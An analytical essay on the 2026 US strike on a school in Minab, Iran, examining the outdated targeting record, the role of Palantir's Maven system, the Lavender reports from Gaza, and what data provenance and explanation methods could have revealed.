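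In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no connection to the official database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, people reviewed the site several times after that, but nobody updated the database, so the analyst's accurate record had no effect. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

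NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises what more than two dozen current and former US officials told Bloomberg about the next stage. The government's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Officials said it cut hours of work to minutes. The school's old classification went into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

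According to The New Indian Express, intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in its classification stayed high throughout. Earlier press reports said that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the available evidence doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

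Bloomberg found, and Hindustan Times also reports, that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target.

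Palantir may be right about its contract, and a later improvement doesn't prove an earlier fault. But staff who think the software checks the age of a record have less reason to check the age themselves. An operator therefore needs a plain list of what the system does not check. Few of the usual explanation methods provide one.

CNN's sources described a different failure, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts that some records needed checking, but commanders disregarded them to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. That order of work was sensible, but the unverified sites were still not safe to attack.

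Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are compatible if some staff expected a warning from Maven while senior commanders bypassed warnings elsewhere in the system. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether the people who approved this target saw an alert about it.

CENTCOM had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. That review was optional, as is a separate procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the intelligence check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

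Livingstone (2026) says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that AI drafted legal justifications for strikes, but gives no source, and the claim remains unverified. The article also cites former officials who blame people rather than AI for the school strike. If software did write the legal case from the same database entry, a lawyer who only approved the text would not have provided an independent check.

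### The dead and the dispute over responsibility

Estimates of the number killed differ:

| Source of the figure | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Amnesty International | 156 people, including 120 children |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 people, including at least 123 children |
| Letter from US senators, citing reports | At least 175 people, including about 120 children |

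In September 2026 a fact-finding mission of independent experts, established by the UN Human Rights Council, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

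The mission thought that the United States had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had been reckless, not just negligent, in failing to verify the target. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This doesn't quite match the account of an old record that nobody corrected. A recent tip about a commander might have led reviewers to worry less about the age of the classification. But the tip would also have needed checking, and the commander's presence would not by itself have made an attack on a full school lawful.

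The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the US State Department said it gave them no credibility. The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense" and said only Iran had committed war crimes. But Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes how the mission, in the same report, also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of lawyers and judges, had already called for the school strike to be investigated as a potential war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

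### What would have exposed the error

Even a perfect explanation of Maven's recommendation would have repeated the mistake. A feature attribution might have accurately shown that the site ranked highly because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but that listing was wrong. An interpretable model would have done no better, because each step of its computation could be correct while the site's classification was false.

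A counterfactual might have helped a little more. If it had stated that Maven would not have recommended the site without the military classification, a careful reviewer would have known which fact to check. But she would still have needed a recent image to discover that the fact was wrong. Explaining the model's output could at most have directed her to the error. Information about the data could have exposed it:

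| Fact about the target | What reports say about Minab | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An old database entry, and perhaps a tip about a commander | A link to the entry, and to the analyst's note of 2019 |
| Age of the data | Satellite images seven years old | The date of the image and of the last full check, next to the recommendation |
| Confidence | High at every stage | The grounds for it, and whether any of them were independent of the entry |
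| Alternatives | A school had stood there for years | A search for civilian uses of the building, including public maps and websites |
| Human checks | Several reviews, but none by a civilian-harm specialist | The name of the person who had compared the entry with a recent image, or a blank |

The confidence row matters because several approvals can look like several pieces of evidence. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if all five trusted the same database entry, the later approvals would add very little. An honest explanation of the high confidence would then have been that everyone had relied on one record.

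CNN's account suggests that even the right information may not be enough. Reviewers can easily come to ignore a warning that appears on hundreds of records. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old data, and five of those 400 sites are no longer military, so only one warning in 80 marks a real error. Software that compares the records with recent images might instead flag 25 sites, including four of the five but missing the other. About one warning in six would then be right, and each could show the conflict, such as a playground inside a supposed naval base.

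The cruder warnings would be worth following too. If comparing a site with a recent image takes half an hour, 20 analysts could check all 400 sites in ten hours. A commander who skipped that work before a war his own side was about to start would struggle to argue that checking wasn't feasible.

The system could also hold back any target with an outdated record until a named person had checked it. A commander could override this, but he would have to write down why, and he might hesitate to give expediency as his reason. A commander who goes ahead despite a warning is also in a worse legal position, since someone who knew about a risk is more blameworthy than someone who reasonably didn't. That may tempt some people to avoid looking, as most participants in Chan's loan experiment did. But a duty to verify makes ignorance a weaker excuse, especially when the person could have found the missing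 fact with one click.

### Lavender and judgments about people

In Minab, the alleged error was false information entered into the system. Explanations may be more useful for targeting systems that infer something uncertain about a person. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people as likely militants. A sample check reportedly found it was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate applied to everyone it marked, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would not have been militants.

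One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch one kind of mistake but would give him almost no evidence about whether the man was a militant. Whatever his formal authority, he could hardly have given his own explanation of why the army had attacked that person.

The reports also cited a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, which listed features that could raise such a rating, including belonging to a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. An officer who learned that a man's rating depended on his changes of address could have objected that war had driven many civilians from their homes. In this case, an explanation of the rating could reveal a bad inference even when every fact behind it was true. But the officer would need time to read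 the explanation, and it would not show whether the man was a militant.

The Israeli army rejected this description. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If so, a rating was only a starting point, and the analysts' own checks provided the justification. The dispute is therefore partly about what the officers did. Records of what they opened and how long they spent could settle that in a way a policy document can't.

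The army's answer, like Palantir's, is that the software organises information and people remain responsible for checking it. This may accurately describe who does what, but it is a good defence only if those people had enough time and information to check it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified at the September hearing, made the same point: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

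### Explanation after the event

After a strike, the US military normally carries out a three-phase battle damage assessment. In the third phase, analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider mission. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the first two phases were complete within a week of the Minab strike, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Sources also said CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to interviews with the people involved, although other commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

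A US official disagreed that this was a lapse, telling CNN that an independent inquiry had replaced the third phase because the incident needed investigators who had no part in the strike. The official said the delay after April, when CENTCOM received the findings, was because failures that went back years needed further investigation.

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database, which is a good reason to keep it from judging its own work, but the need for independence is a weaker reason to withhold practical lessons. The US Air Force often investigates a serious accident twice, once to prevent another and once to produce a report for release. With a similar arrangement, commanders could learn from a quick investigation within days that a class of records was unreliable, while a slower one decided who was to blame.

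Legislators have struggled to get an account of the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators demanded the full inquiry, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent another such strike. Human Rights Watch told The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) that anything less than a thorough and transparent investigation would be a whitewash. In October, people familiar with the matter said senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said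 the investigation was still under way.

The September hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which can take evidence but can't pass laws. Witnesses proposed several changes:

- Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to collect data from operations and use after-action reviews to find out whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly.
- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved.
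- Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, asked policymakers to consider whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, and called for more AI education across the military.
- Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions.

Feldstein's proposal would supply the evidence needed by anyone who relies on tested performance. It should include targets that commanders rejected, or the Pentagon will learn only about the recommendations that commanders accepted. It also needs staff and money, but a Pentagon inspector general's review in May found that the department had lost or reassigned civilian-harm personnel and ended funding for a platform to manage the data.

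Klasing's proposal would close a gap in current law, which doesn't specifically require the Pentagon to say whether AI contributed to an incident. But simply stating that AI was involved would reveal little about Minab, since Maven was part of the whole targeting process. A useful entry would also have to identify the data behind the recommendation, the warnings that people saw and the checks they made.

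Chapa warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a particular recommendation, and that small changes in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output. Saving the inputs and the software version would help. For Minab, though, investigators seem to have identified the main failures without examining the inner workings of a model. They needed the database's history, the 2019 note and the testimony of the people who approved the target.

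Congress has also considered forcing the Pentagon to release what it already knows. The House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. However, the House's 30 days don't begin as long as the Pentagon calls the inquiry ongoing, and officials say it has been all but complete for months.
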